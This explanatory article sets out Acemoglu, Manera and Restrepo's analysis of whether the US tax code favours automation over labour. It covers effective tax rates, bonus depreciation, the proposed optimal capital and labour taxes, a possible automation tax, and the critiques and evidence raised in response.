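# Andrea Manera's tax proposals for correcting the US tax code's bias toward automation

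## How does the US tax code treat machines and workers differently?

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued that US taxes fall much more heavily on work than on equipment and software, and that companies therefore automate more jobs than is good for the country. They proposed lowering taxes on labor and raising effective taxes on capital, for instance by reducing write-offs for new equipment. If that is politically impossible, they would add a special tax on capital that replaces workers for little gain.

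The paper appeared in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, a journal and conference series of the Brookings Institution. At the time, Acemoglu was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Restrepo was a professor at Boston University, and Manera was a graduate student in economics at MIT. Manera joined the International Monetary Fund as an economist in 2022, after the paper came out. The three restated their argument for policymakers in an MIT research brief. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI.

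### Tasks, machines and workers

The argument rests on a task-based model, in which production consists of many tasks, each done by capital or labor, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are ordered from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where people have the greatest advantage over machines. At some point in this order the two cost the same, and companies use machines for the tasks before that point and workers for the tasks after it.

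Taxes can lead a company to buy a machine even when a worker would cost less before tax. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $103. If taxes add $25 to the cost of the worker and $5 to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $125 and the machine costs $108, so the company buys the machine.

In this model, cheaper capital leads companies to put more machinery into tasks that machines already do, which raises the demand for people in the remaining tasks. It also leads companies to automate tasks that people do, which displaces workers. A standard textbook model includes only the first effect, so in that model more productive capital always raises the demand for labor. In the task-based model, automation can lower that demand, and it always lowers the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

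A company at the break-even point is nearly indifferent between the machine and the worker, so the last tasks it automates add almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation, which displaces workers while cutting costs only slightly. The model also includes a labor market wedge (written ρ), the gap between a worker's wage and the value of what the worker gives up by working. Where such a gap exists, too few people have jobs even before any tax.

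### Measuring the two taxes

An effective tax rate is the share of the return to capital or labor that the whole tax system takes, after deductions and write-offs. For labor, Acemoglu and colleagues subtracted the value a worker receives from what the employer pays. Income tax takes an average of about 10 percent of wages for earners below the top 5 percent, and payroll tax takes 15.3 percent. Health insurance and pension contributions are exempt from both taxes, but workers value a dollar of these benefits at about 65 cents, and the researchers count the other 35 cents as a tax. The total comes to about 25.5 percent of compensation. They left out the top earners because most jobs at risk from automation pay mid-range wages, and they found that averages for all earners would give nearly the same result.

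Their higher figure for labor, 33.5 percent, also counts the public support that people lose when they take a job. The authors drew here on earlier research, which found that the government spends about $4,900 a year more on a person who leaves employment. That is roughly 8 percent of average compensation. Their main comparisons use the lower figure. (The March 2020 conference draft had a different one again, above 28.5 percent, which survives in Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).)

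The effective tax rate on capital is harder to calculate. The authors compared what a company earns on one more machine, after wear and tear, with what the investor keeps after all taxes. If the machine earns 5 percent a year and the investor keeps 4.5, the effective rate is 10 percent. Several taxes account for the difference, and they vary by type of business. An ordinary corporation pays corporate income tax, and then its shareholders pay tax on dividends and capital gains. Partnerships and other "pass-through" businesses pay no federal corporate tax, and their owners report the profits on their personal returns. Interest payments and write-offs reduce taxable income in both cases. The authors calculated a rate for each combination of business type and financing, then averaged the rates, weighting each by its share of investment.

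The effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Manera and coauthors calculated that the decline from 2000 to the 2010s would have been about half as large if the write-off rules of 2000 had stayed in place. Lower taxes on profits account for much of the rest. They estimate that corporations paid 35 percent of their profits in tax in 2000 and 26.4 percent in 2011. Business buildings were once taxed at a lower rate than equipment and are now taxed at a higher one, but the researchers set them aside because equipment and software are what replace workers.

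### What a faster write-off is worth

A company that buys a machine ordinarily deducts the price from its profits over the machine's tax life, a number of years set by law for each kind of asset. The amount it can deduct each year is the depreciation allowance. Accelerated depreciation lets companies deduct the cost faster than the asset loses value. Bonus depreciation is an extra first-year deduction. When the bonus is 100 percent, the company deducts the whole cost in the first year, which is called full expensing.

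Under the ordinary accelerated rules, a company that buys a $100,000 machine with a ten-year tax life can deduct $10,000 in the first year, $18,000 in the second and $14,400 in the third, with smaller amounts up to the eleventh. A 50 percent bonus raises the first-year deduction to $55,000, and full expensing raises it to $100,000. The deductions always total $100,000, but later ones are worth less. At a discount rate of 4.36 percent a year, the return that the authors assume for shareholders, the ordinary deductions are worth about $85,500 today. Full expensing therefore raises their present value by about $14,500, which is worth about $3,000 at a corporate tax rate of 21 percent.

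This looks like little beside a price of $100,000. But the effective tax rate is a share of the machine's net return, which is also small. For a corporation that finances the machine with its shareholders' money, the authors' formula for the gross return the machine must earn each year is

(r + δ) × (1 − ατ) / (1 − τ),

where r is the return that shareholders require, δ the yearly loss in the machine's value, τ the corporate tax rate and α the present value of the write-offs per dollar of cost. With the authors' averages for equipment, δ is about 14.8 percent. Under the ordinary schedule (α = 0.855) the machine must earn about 19.9 percent gross, or 5.1 percent after its loss in value, to leave 4.36 percent for shareholders. That is a tax of about 14 percent. Under full expensing α equals 1, the two brackets cancel, and the corporate tax on the new machine is zero. In effect the government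 pays 21 percent of the price up front and takes 21 percent of the proceeds later, like a silent partner. Only the shareholders' own taxes remain.

Debt can push the tax rate on a machine below zero. A corporation that borrows to buy the machine also deducts the interest, which saves it $21 in tax for every $100 of interest. Its lenders pay only about $17 in tax on that $100, by the authors' estimate, partly because about a third of corporate bonds are held in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. Since full expensing has already eliminated the corporate tax on the machine, the government in effect subsidizes it by about $4 for every $100 of interest.

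The Congressional Research Service finds a much larger subsidy. Its *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment Under Current Law* (2025) puts the effective tax rate on corporate equipment at 9.3 percent when it is financed with shareholders' money and −21.2 percent when it is financed with borrowed money. The two studies' estimates differ partly because companies deduct all the interest they pay, including the part that only makes up for inflation, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues used inflation-adjusted interest rates.

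### The law since 2000

Congress introduced bonus depreciation as a temporary stimulus, and kept bringing it back.

| When the company bought the equipment | First-year bonus |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 30 percent |
| 2004 | 50 percent |
| 2008–2017 | 50 percent (100 percent from September 2010 to the end of 2011) |
| 2018–2022 | 100 percent |
| 2023 | 80 percent |
| 2024 | 60 percent |
| January 1–19, 2025 | 40 percent |
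| After January 19, 2025 | 100 percent, with no end date |

The 2017 law would have cut the bonus to 20 percent in 2026 and to zero in 2027. The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, instead made the 100 percent deduction permanent, as IRS guidance (2026) confirms. It also extended full expensing to factory buildings. Congress's revenue estimators put the cost of the permanent bonus at about $363 billion over ten years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*.

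In October 2026 the MIT Stone Center still put today's effective tax at 5 percent on software and equipment and 25.5 percent on labor, both estimates from the 2020 paper. For capital, the Congressional Research Service's more recent *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the rate on corporate equipment at 3.3 percent under the new law, down from 10.8 percent when bonus depreciation was 40 percent, and the rate on corporate software at 1.8 percent. For noncorporate businesses, the rates are −2.9 percent on equipment and −5.5 percent on software. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison with the 2020 figures, but if anything the old 5 percent now looks slightly high.

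### Does a change in timing matter this much?

Eric Zwick, a University of Chicago economist who discussed the paper at the Brookings conference, doubted that bonus depreciation could have such a large effect. In *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, Zwick (2020) pointed out that it changes when companies take their deductions but not the total, so its whole value comes from discounting. When interest rates are low, the subsidy is small and the effective tax rate should not move much. A cut in the corporate tax rate, by contrast, lowers the total tax bill.

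The example of the $100,000 machine supports him on one measure but not the other. At a discount rate of 2 percent, full expensing is worth about $1,500 instead of $3,000. But the return that shareholders require has also fallen by about half, so the tax under the ordinary schedule is still about 14 percent of the return, and full expensing still reduces it to zero. The effective rate is therefore sensitive to timing even when interest rates are low. The cost of using the machine, which a company considers when choosing between a machine and a worker, is much less sensitive. Full expensing lowers it by just under 4 percent at the higher discount rate and by about 2 percent at the lower one. The Congressional Research Service found the same pattern across the economy in 2025, when restoring full expensing cut the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by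 an estimated 1.4 percent. So the fall from 20 percent to 5 percent probably makes the shift toward machines sound larger than it was.

In the comment that Brookings printed with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Zwick also objected that they estimate the corporate tax rate from each year's tax revenue. A generous write-off lowers revenue in the year of purchase and raises it later, so revenue data can make a delay in tax look like a tax cut. Acemoglu and colleagues use taxes actually paid because many corporations pay less than the statutory rate. They treat the average rate as a blend of the rates that different companies face on their next dollar of profit.

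That choice seems defensible but risky, because taxes paid in a given year also reflect old investments. The error is probably limited, since the authors subtract depreciation allowances from profits before dividing, which should remove some of the distortion. As write-offs approach 100 percent, the corporate rate also almost drops out of the formula for shareholder-financed machines, so an error in the rate matters least when bonus depreciation is largest. For machines bought with borrowed money, a corporate rate that is too low would hide part of the subsidy and lead the authors to understate their case.

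The same choices explain why their rates are lower than the Congressional Budget Office's 2014 estimates. The budget office used the statutory corporate rate and left out bonus depreciation because Congress might not renew it. Zwick thought that the budget office also had the timing of deductions in mind. Bonus depreciation is now permanent, so the concern about renewal no longer applies.

Zwick agreed that the tax burden on capital has fallen over time, and he considered this the more important message. He was less sure about the comparison with the early 1980s. Companies could then claim an investment tax credit, which directly reduced their tax bill when they bought equipment, and Zwick believed the authors had left it out of their rates for those years. He judged that the credit and the fast write-offs of the time were together more generous to capital than the recent bonus rules. If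 he is right, the low taxes on machines since 2000 are partly a return to an older policy.

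## What tax rates do the authors propose, and would they create jobs?

Acemoglu and colleagues propose an effective tax rate of 26.65 percent on equipment and software, up from about 10 percent in the 2010s, and 18.22 percent on labor, down from about 25.5 percent. The change would leave total revenue the same. The authors call the proposed rates optimal because, in their model, no other pair makes households better off while still paying for the same government spending.

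The authors suggest raising the tax rate on capital through higher corporate income taxes and smaller depreciation allowances, which means cutting back or abolishing accelerated and bonus depreciation. They suggest cutting payroll taxes to lower the rate on labor by about 7 points, roughly half of the 15.3 percent payroll tax. (They write that this would eliminate the tax "almost entirely," which fits their numbers only if they mean either the workers' half or the employers' half.) They consider a wealth tax less direct. It falls on a rich person's fortune, whatever form that takes, and need not make machines more expensive for companies to use.

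A higher corporate tax rate would do little to discourage automation unless Congress also cut the write-offs. Full expensing cancels the corporate tax on a shareholder-financed machine whatever the rate, and if the company borrows, a higher rate makes the machine cheaper. Raising the rate from 21 to 28 percent would increase the subsidy for borrowing from about $4 to about $11 for every $100 of interest. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), where companies automate too much, a proportional tax on profits likewise leaves automation unchanged because it shrinks the profit from every choice by the same fraction.

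Abolishing bonus depreciation alone would not raise the effective tax rate on equipment to 26.65 percent. In 2000, when there was no bonus depreciation and the corporate tax rate was higher, the effective rate was only about 20 percent. To reach the target, Congress would need slower write-offs than those of 2000, a higher corporate tax rate, tighter limits on deducting interest, or some combination of these.

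### Where the two rates come from

The optimal rates depend mainly on supply elasticities. A supply elasticity is the percentage change in the capital or labor supplied when its after-tax return rises by one percent. If people respond strongly to a tax, the tax does more damage for each dollar it raises, so the rate should be lower. The authors' formulas are

τk / (1 − τk) = [μ / (1 + μ)] / εk

τl / (1 − τl) = [μ / (1 + μ)] / εl − ρ / (1 + μ)

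where τk and τl are the tax rates on capital and labor, εk and εl their supply elasticities, and ρ the labor market wedge. The remaining term, μ, is the social value of public funds. The proposed rates imply that μ is about 0.31, so one more dollar of tax revenue costs the public about $1.31.

The authors use an elasticity of 0.70 for labor, near the top of a range of 0.46 to 0.76 from earlier studies of working hours and employment. They use 0.65 for capital, based on studies of wealth taxes. They set the wedge at 0.15 because workers who lose a job typically earn 5 to 25 percent less in the long run. If a worker's next-best option pays 15 percent less, the present job pays about 15 percent more than it needs to.

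With these values, μ/(1 + μ) is about 0.236. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.363 for capital, which corresponds to a tax rate of 26.6 percent. Dividing by 0.70 gives 0.337 for labor. Subtracting the wedge term of 0.115 leaves 0.222, which corresponds to a tax rate of 18.2 percent.

Without the wedge term, labor's rate would be about 25 percent, close to capital's, though both could then come down because they would raise more than the government needs. The difference in elasticities therefore accounts for little more than one point of the gap between the two rates, and the wedge for the other seven. The reasoning is that the government should tax work less because the wedge already keeps employment too low. Once both rates are right, the prices of machines and workers reflect their value to society, and companies automate the right number of tasks without any further tax.

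### What the model predicts

Compared with the tax system of the 2010s, the optimal rates raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points, to 56.78 percent. The range of automated tasks shrinks by 4.1 percent. If the current tax rate on labor is 33.5 percent, a higher estimate that includes lost public benefits, employment rises by 6.07 percent. For most of the other tax rates and elasticities the authors tried, employment rises by between 2 and 10 percent.

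In October 2026 the MIT Stone Center described the 4 percent gain as an improvement on "the current system," but the calculation starts from the 10 percent capital tax rate of the 2010s. The rate is now about half that, so the model would probably show a larger gain starting from today's rate.

Welfare rises by only 0.38 percent, measured as the increase in consumption that would make households equally well off. The gain is small because people who take jobs give up time they value. In the 2010s system, a worker whose output was worth $100 received about $74.50 after tax and, with a 15 percent wedge, gave up time worth about $63. The net gain from the first extra job was therefore about $37, and the gain per job falls to about $30 as taxes approach the optimum. The higher tax on capital also has a cost, since the authors' figures imply that the capital stock shrinks by about 7 percent. The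 authors attribute the small gain to a standard result in tax theory, that gains and losses nearly cancel near an optimum. The model has a single representative household, so the 0.38 percent excludes any benefit from a more equal distribution of income.

The authors also asked what other reforms could have achieved with the revenue the government gave up by cutting capital taxes after 2000. Each reform below costs 10.49 percent of the revenue collected in 2000.

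| Reform, starting from 2000 | Capital rate | Labor rate | Change in employment | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capital tax cuts to the mid-2010s | 10% | 25.5% | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Labor tax cut only | 20% | 21.09% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Optimal mix | 26.65% | 18.22% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

A reform that includes an automation tax falls between the first two. The 2017 tax cut raised employment by a further 0.46 percent in the model, and the authors' totals imply a cost of more than $180,000 per job. Capital tax cuts create so few jobs largely because companies also use the cheaper capital to automate more tasks. A labor tax cut reduces automation.

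All of these results come from a model and have not been observed. Zwick suspected that the cost of the actual tax cuts was overstated, because companies pay back part of the cuts in later years. Even if faster write-offs, which made up half of the cuts, had cost nothing, the rest would have cost about $81,000 per job, still well above the figure for a labor tax cut.

### How elastic is the supply of capital?

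The economists who discussed the paper at Brookings mostly doubted the capital elasticity of 0.65. Zwick pointed to an estimate of 6 to 14, which Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro derived from the first round of bonus depreciation. Robert Hall of Stanford called anything below one extremely low. He argued that the saving habits of a typical household are irrelevant because wealthy people supply most capital, and he suggested an optimal capital tax rate of around 10 percent. Lawrence Katz of Harvard objected more mildly that the capital elasticity could be above one because capital moves easily between countries, and that the labor elasticity could be lower than the authors assumed.

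The disagreement over the elasticity greatly affects the proposed rate. If μ stays at 0.31, the optimal capital tax is about 19 percent with an elasticity of 1, about 11 percent with an elasticity of 2, and about 4 percent with an elasticity of 6.

The capital elasticity matters less for the claim that the tax code is biased against labor. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that the bias remains at a capital elasticity of one, even with no labor market wedge. Under their formulas, at the tax rates of the 2010s, the bias disappears when the elasticity reaches about 2.8, or about 2.2 with no wedge. At today's capital tax rate of about 5 percent, the elasticity would have to be about 6, or 4.5 with no wedge. So Katz's objection would make the reform smaller without reversing it, whereas an elasticity of 6 to 14 would reverse it. Zwick did not claim that the reform should be reversed, and thought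 the paper's qualitative results were more reliable than its numbers.

The authors replied that the estimate of 6 to 14 comes from a temporary subsidy, and companies rush to invest before such a subsidy ends. Acemoglu added that a single company may find capital easily while total household saving responds much less. Studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. The Danish researchers extrapolated theirs to the long run and got 0.58 for the wealthy and 1.15 for the very wealthy.

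These replies rule out the highest estimates, but 0.65 still looks low. If Hall is right about who supplies capital, the figure for the very wealthy is more relevant. That figure rises to 1.9 if investments earn 7 percent a year after tax instead of 5, which would put the optimal capital rate at about 11 percent, almost exactly the actual rate in the 2010s.

Capital mobility is another problem. The authors note that the wealth tax studies come from small, open economies and so presumably include the effect of money moving abroad. But investors can avoid a US tax on machines by buying them in another country, which generally wouldn't help them avoid a wealth tax because it applies to their assets wherever they are. The authors prefer corporate taxes to wealth taxes because the two work differently, and for the same reason wealth tax studies may be a poor guide to how investors would respond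 to a tax on machines.

### Frictions in the markets for capital and labor

The wedge in the model applies only to labor. Zwick objected that a large body of corporate finance research finds frictions in capital markets too. For example, lenders know less about a project than the company does, so some good investments never get funding. If there is too little investment even before any tax, the argument for taxing labor more lightly applies to capital as well.

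Acemoglu and colleagues answered that they know of no simple way to measure a capital wedge, and that companies can already deduct the interest they pay, which more than makes up for any extra cost of borrowing. When they assumed that companies raise all their money from shareholders, which removes this advantage, the tax rate on capital rose only from 10 to 12 percent and the results barely changed. The true size of the capital wedge is unknown, but setting it to 0.15, equal to the labor wedge, roughly halved the gains in employment and welfare. Employment would still rise by about 2 percent, which is substantial.

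Katz questioned the labor wedge. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers have documented a large decline in American workers' bargaining power. With less power, workers earn less over and above what they give up by working, so the wedge should have shrunk. Katz thought this could have offset the fall in capital taxes, so the tax code's bias toward automation may not have grown. This is a stronger objection to the authors' account of how the bias changed than to their proposal. Their conclusions hold when they halve the wedge, and the bias remains when they remove it, although the optimal tax rates for labor and capital would then be nearly equal.

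### What happened to jobs when write-offs grew

Olivier Blanchard, another participant at the conference, was disappointed that the paper had so little direct evidence on how taxes affect automation. Some evidence shows that companies buy fewer robots when the tax treatment worsens. In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for automation from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. Robot installations in the affected industries then fell, according to *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF regards the drop as a reason to avoid such taxes.

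US evidence suggests that making machines cheaper can increase employment, which counts against the authors' argument. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, compared US counties between 2002 and 2012. Bonus depreciation is worth most for equipment with a long tax life, so it gave a larger subsidy to counties whose industries buy such equipment. Employment grew 2.1 percent more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The researchers estimated the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 per job.

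That is far below the model's $162,851, but the figures measure different things. Garrett and colleagues divided the cost of ten years of bonus depreciation by an estimated 6.24 million jobs, while the model compares two permanent tax systems. The 6.24 million is also a rough extrapolation. It equals 5.7 percent of US employment, a large effect for a policy that lowered the cost of investment by about 2.25 percent. The researchers caution that their method cannot show whether total US employment rose, because job gains in some counties may have been offset by losses in others.

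Their later results fit the model better. The exposed counties made no further job gains after 2005, although bonus depreciation returned in 2008 and companies responded with even more investment. Average earnings per worker fell slightly. In the industries most likely to lose jobs to automation, employment at first rose faster than elsewhere, then fell faster after 2006. The researchers suggest that companies first used the bonus to replace aging equipment, then moved to methods that need fewer people once they expected the bonus to last.

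Evidence from factories conflicts most clearly with the model. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census data to follow manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of plants that gained most from bonus depreciation with the rest. By 2011 the first group had increased its capital by 7.8 percent and its employment by 9.5 percent relative to the second. The number of production workers, whom machines would be expected to replace, rose by 11.5 percent. In the model, the capital tax cuts up to the mid-2010s raise capital by 5.64 percent and employment by only 1.01 percent.

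Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the increase in production jobs to growth. The subsidy lowered costs, so the plants produced more and needed more of every input. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors that gained less from the bonus. If so, the national increase in jobs would be smaller. This possibility weakens the evidence that bonus depreciation creates jobs overall. It lends less support to the idea that the bonus led factories to replace people, because the researchers separated the effects of growth and substitution and found that machines and production workers complement each other. They found similar results with industry-level data, and the job gains were larger in industries that were more likely to adopt robots.

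Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, studied states that adopted a federal incentive for faster write-offs, comparing eligible firms with ineligible ones. Eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers, but within two years they also cut jobs made up of routine tasks. The hiring and the cuts roughly offset each other, so total employment did not change significantly. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this displacement, but their model has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show one group losing while another gains.

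The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* goes further, arguing that automation raises wages and employment overall and that the United States has therefore had too little of it outside manufacturing. The studies of write-offs do not support so broad a claim, because none of them found higher average pay or measured employment in the whole economy. They also cover equipment that companies bought before the recent advances in AI, which may replace workers more easily than that equipment did.

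Still, if machines and factory workers complement each other as closely as Curtis and colleagues found, higher taxes on capital would eliminate more manufacturing jobs than the model predicts. The proposal would then depend more heavily on its payroll tax cut. The evidence for that cut is more favorable, since companies do seem to automate when labor becomes expensive. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares similar manufacturers on either side of state borders and finds that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average. A payroll tax cut might reduce automation by less than a comparable minimum wage increase raises it, because workers would probably receive part of the cut as higher pay.

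## When do the authors want an extra tax on automation?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo want an automation tax only if Congress cannot adopt the optimal rates on capital and labor. It would be an extra tax on capital used in tasks where labor is still nearly as cheap. In their basic model, this tax is unnecessary if both ordinary rates are optimal.

### Why optimal taxes make it unnecessary

The result follows a 1971 theorem on production efficiency by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that if a government can freely tax everything that households buy and sell, it should not interfere with how companies produce, even though raising revenue inevitably discourages some work and saving. If the government wants more people to have jobs, for example, it can cut the tax on labor. It could also push companies to give people tasks that machines do more cheaply, but the country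 would then produce less from the same workers and machines.

The same logic holds in the authors' model. Households supply a given amount of capital and labor only if they receive certain after-tax returns. Any output beyond those returns can go to public services or more consumption. The best division of tasks is therefore the one that yields the most output, and companies choose that division when they minimize their costs. The labor market wedge does not change this conclusion, because the lower optimal tax on labor already corrects for the wedge.

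This reasoning requires the wedge to be the same in every task. In companion research, the authors let it vary. Companies then automate partly to keep profits they would otherwise share with workers, and an automation tax may help even when the other taxes are optimal.

### Why the last automated tasks are worth stopping

An extra tax on automation becomes useful if labor taxes cannot fall or capital taxes cannot rise. Capital owners may have enough political influence to block an increase, for example, or Congress may fear that investors will move their money abroad. Employment then stays too low, and a tax on automation can raise it.

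Suppose a task costs $100 by hand and $95 by machine, so the company buys the machine and saves $5. As in the earlier example, the worker gave up time worth only about $63 to do the job. If the worker finds no other job, society loses about $37 to save $5. An automation tax of 10.15 percent raises the machine's cost above $100, so the company keeps the worker.

If the machine costs $80, the company still buys it. The authors' tax would not apply, because it covers only tasks where a machine saves 10.15 percent or less.

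This example leaves out workers' moves to other tasks. Taken literally, it would justify stopping the $80 machine too, since the $37 loss exceeds the $20 saving. If three-quarters of the displaced work moves to other tasks where it is worth just as much, the loss falls to about $9, which is more than the $5 saving but less than the $20 saving.

The general argument compares a very small cost with a larger gain. Let θ be the share of tasks that machines do. A small increase in θ changes welfare by

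dW/dθ = Wl × lθ + Wk × kθ + (1 + μ) × fθ

where lθ and kθ are the resulting changes in labor and capital, Wl and Wk the value to society of a little more of each, fθ the direct change in output and μ the social value of public funds. At the level of automation that companies choose, fθ is zero, because they have already made every switch that saves money. More automation reduces employment, which is already too low, and attracts more capital, which low taxes have already made too plentiful. Both remaining terms are negative, so a little less automation raises welfare.

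A small tax on automation helps, but a large one can do harm, because the cost of the tax grows faster than its benefit as the rate rises. Doubling the rate roughly doubles the number of tasks that companies leave to workers, and therefore the gain in employment. It also doubles the average saving that companies give up on each of those tasks, so the total cost roughly quadruples.

The argument also depends on what limits automation. If companies have stopped automating because no machine can yet do the next task, the last task they automated may have saved them a lot of money. In that case, automating that task is not so-so automation, and preventing it could make society worse off.

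### Three reforms short of the optimal taxes

The authors calculated the best automation tax under three different limits on policy. All three calculations start from the taxes of the 2010s.

| Reform | Automation tax | Capital tax | Labor tax | Change in employment | Labor share | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax only | 10.15% | 10% | 25.5% | +1.14% | 57.93% | +0.09% |
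| With a capital tax cut | 12.90% | 8.39% | 25.5% | +1.59% | 58.44% | +0.14% |
| With a labor tax cut | 13.07% | 10% | 24.89% | +1.96% | 58.54% | +0.18% |
| Optimal taxes, for comparison | None | 26.65% | 18.22% | +4.02% | 56.78% | +0.38% |

The automation tax itself raises no money in the model because companies stop using capital in the tasks it covers, as Acemoglu and colleagues note in their appendix. Government revenue still rises by 1.41 percent when the tax is the only change, since more people work and pay tax on their wages. The other two reforms use this gain to pay for a cut in capital or labor taxes. Total output hardly changes, falling by 0.10 percent with the automation tax alone and rising by 0.16 to 0.20 percent when a tax cut accompanies it.

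The plan to limit automation includes a cut in capital taxes, which helps workers because companies need both the tasks that machines do and those that people do. When software that handles a company's invoices becomes cheaper, the company can sell more and may need more salespeople. The authors assume that companies cannot easily substitute one task for another, so if automated tasks become 10 percent cheaper, companies use only about 5 percent more of them relative to other tasks. A larger share of spending then goes to the work that people do. The automation tax keeps companies from also using the cheaper capital to automate more tasks. In some versions of the model, the best policy even subsidizes capital in tasks where machines have a large advantage.

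The same mechanism explains why the labor share rises by 1.93 to 2.54 percentage points under these reforms but by only 0.78 points under the optimal taxes. The optimal taxes and the reform with a capital tax cut reduce the range of automated tasks by about the same amount, but the optimal taxes also make capital much more expensive. Companies cannot easily do without the automated tasks, so they spend a larger share of their budget on them, which offsets part of labor's gain. The optimal taxes are still the better policy because they raise both employment and welfare at least twice as much as any of the three reforms.

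An automation tax is itself a tax on capital, so it may seem impossible if Congress refuses to raise capital taxes. For that case, the authors suggest a 13.07 percent labor subsidy and a tax at the same rate on the output of the tasks they want people to keep. The subsidy and tax cancel out for a company that uses workers for these tasks, while a company that uses machines pays the tax without receiving the subsidy. The subsidy costs exactly as much as the output tax raises.

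When the automation tax is the only change, the best rate ranges from about 5.6 to 12.7 percent in the authors' alternative calculations, depending on the assumptions, and employment rises by 0.62 to 2.23 percent. The lowest rate comes from a model in which capital markets have a wedge as large as the one in the labor market. With a capital supply elasticity of one, which critics of the paper considered more plausible than 0.65, the best rate is 6.76 percent and employment rises by only 0.62 percent. The best rate would probably be higher if the calculation started from today's capital tax of about 5 percent.

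### Could a tax authority identify the right tasks?

The authors assume in their calculations that the government knows what each task would cost by hand and by machine. In a comment that Brookings printed with the paper, Katz doubted that tax authorities could find out these costs. The US tax code distinguishes assets by how long they last and by broad type, such as equipment or software, but not by the tasks they perform. A single type such as software includes both programs that make workers more productive and programs that replace them.

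Katz considered two ways to approximate the tax. Researchers could study which kinds of assets replace workers in which occupations, and Congress could set tax rates on those assets accordingly, though he expected this to be daunting. Alternatively, a company's capital tax rate could depend on whether it keeps its workers after investing, but so many other things affect hiring that such a rule might cause new distortions. He thought it more practical to subsidize the wages of workers at risk of displacement, or to train them for work that new technology makes more valuable.

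*The AI Layoff Trap* is somewhat more hopeful about measurement. A tax on automation requires the government to observe how much each company automates, which may become easier because AI purchases leave procurement records. These records would be most useful for a tax on all automation, because the tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose also depends on how much money each machine saves, which the records don't show. The company may know, but it would have a reason to exaggerate, because a large enough saving would exempt it from the tax.

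Zwick expected companies to relabel their assets to avoid an automation tax, as they already do to obtain bonus depreciation. "Cost segregation" consultants help them reclassify parts of new buildings, such as fixed interior features, as shorter-lived assets that qualify for the bonus. The business is large enough to have its own professional society. Zwick thought an automation tax would be much harder to enforce than bonus depreciation, which builds on existing rules.

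The costs of enforcement and avoidance could outweigh the benefit of an automation tax. In the model, which leaves out these costs, the tax by itself improves welfare by the equivalent of only nine cents for every $100 that households consume.

### Foreign competition and larger advances

Katz also objected that the model leaves out foreign competition. Suppose a foreign company uses the $95 machine while its American competitor keeps the $100 worker. The American company may lose its customers, and the worker may lose the job anyway. Katz pointed to research on France by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that automation led to significant job growth only in industries that compete internationally, where less-skilled workers gained jobs too. If the same is true in the United States, an automation tax could destroy jobs in industries that compete with foreign producers. This is a serious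 problem for the proposal because manufacturing, where companies use many robots, faces heavy foreign competition.

Modest automation also sometimes leads to much larger advances, which makes the tax harder to target. Katz gave the hypothetical example of self-driving long-haul trucks. At first they might displace many drivers and save little money, which would make them an obvious target for the tax. But they could also encourage investment in new highways and freight systems, and make long-distance transport much cheaper or faster. Producers of perishable food could then sell to distant markets, and the extra trade could create jobs in short-haul trucking and logistics. A tax based on the first trucks' savings would miss these later benefits, so even perfect information about a company's present costs might not identify so-so automation.

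Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax needed more thought. He replied that the optimal taxes would make it unnecessary, and that if it proves impractical, the government can reduce the excessive subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes instead. This is a good defense of the main proposal but a weaker one of the automation tax, which the authors designed for a Congress that will not make those changes. The authors also caution that raising capital taxes toward the optimal rate does not necessarily improve welfare when labor taxes cannot fall, so Congress cannot safely make that change alone.

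### Steering innovation

Optimal taxes may not be enough if companies have already developed too much automation technology. The basic model treats inventing and adopting a machine as a single decision, but Acemoglu and colleagues separate the two in an extension. Developers can create technology that automates work or gives people new tasks. It is cheapest for them to continue in the direction of earlier research, and they receive only part of the value of what they create.

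If a shift toward new tasks would cost developers $60 and add $100 to output, but they would receive only $30 of that, they will not make the shift, although society would gain. The authors therefore suggest that the government may need to subsidize the creation of new tasks and temporarily discourage research on automation. They compare this to climate policy, where a carbon tax alone may not be enough if clean technology starts far behind. Once the government has corrected the direction of research and set optimal taxes, it again has no reason to tax companies for adopting machines.

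The same model would justify encouraging more automation if past research had produced too little. The authors think past tax policy probably led to too much, but they did not measure the size of the problem or calculate how large a subsidy should be.

### Would more expensive robots save jobs?

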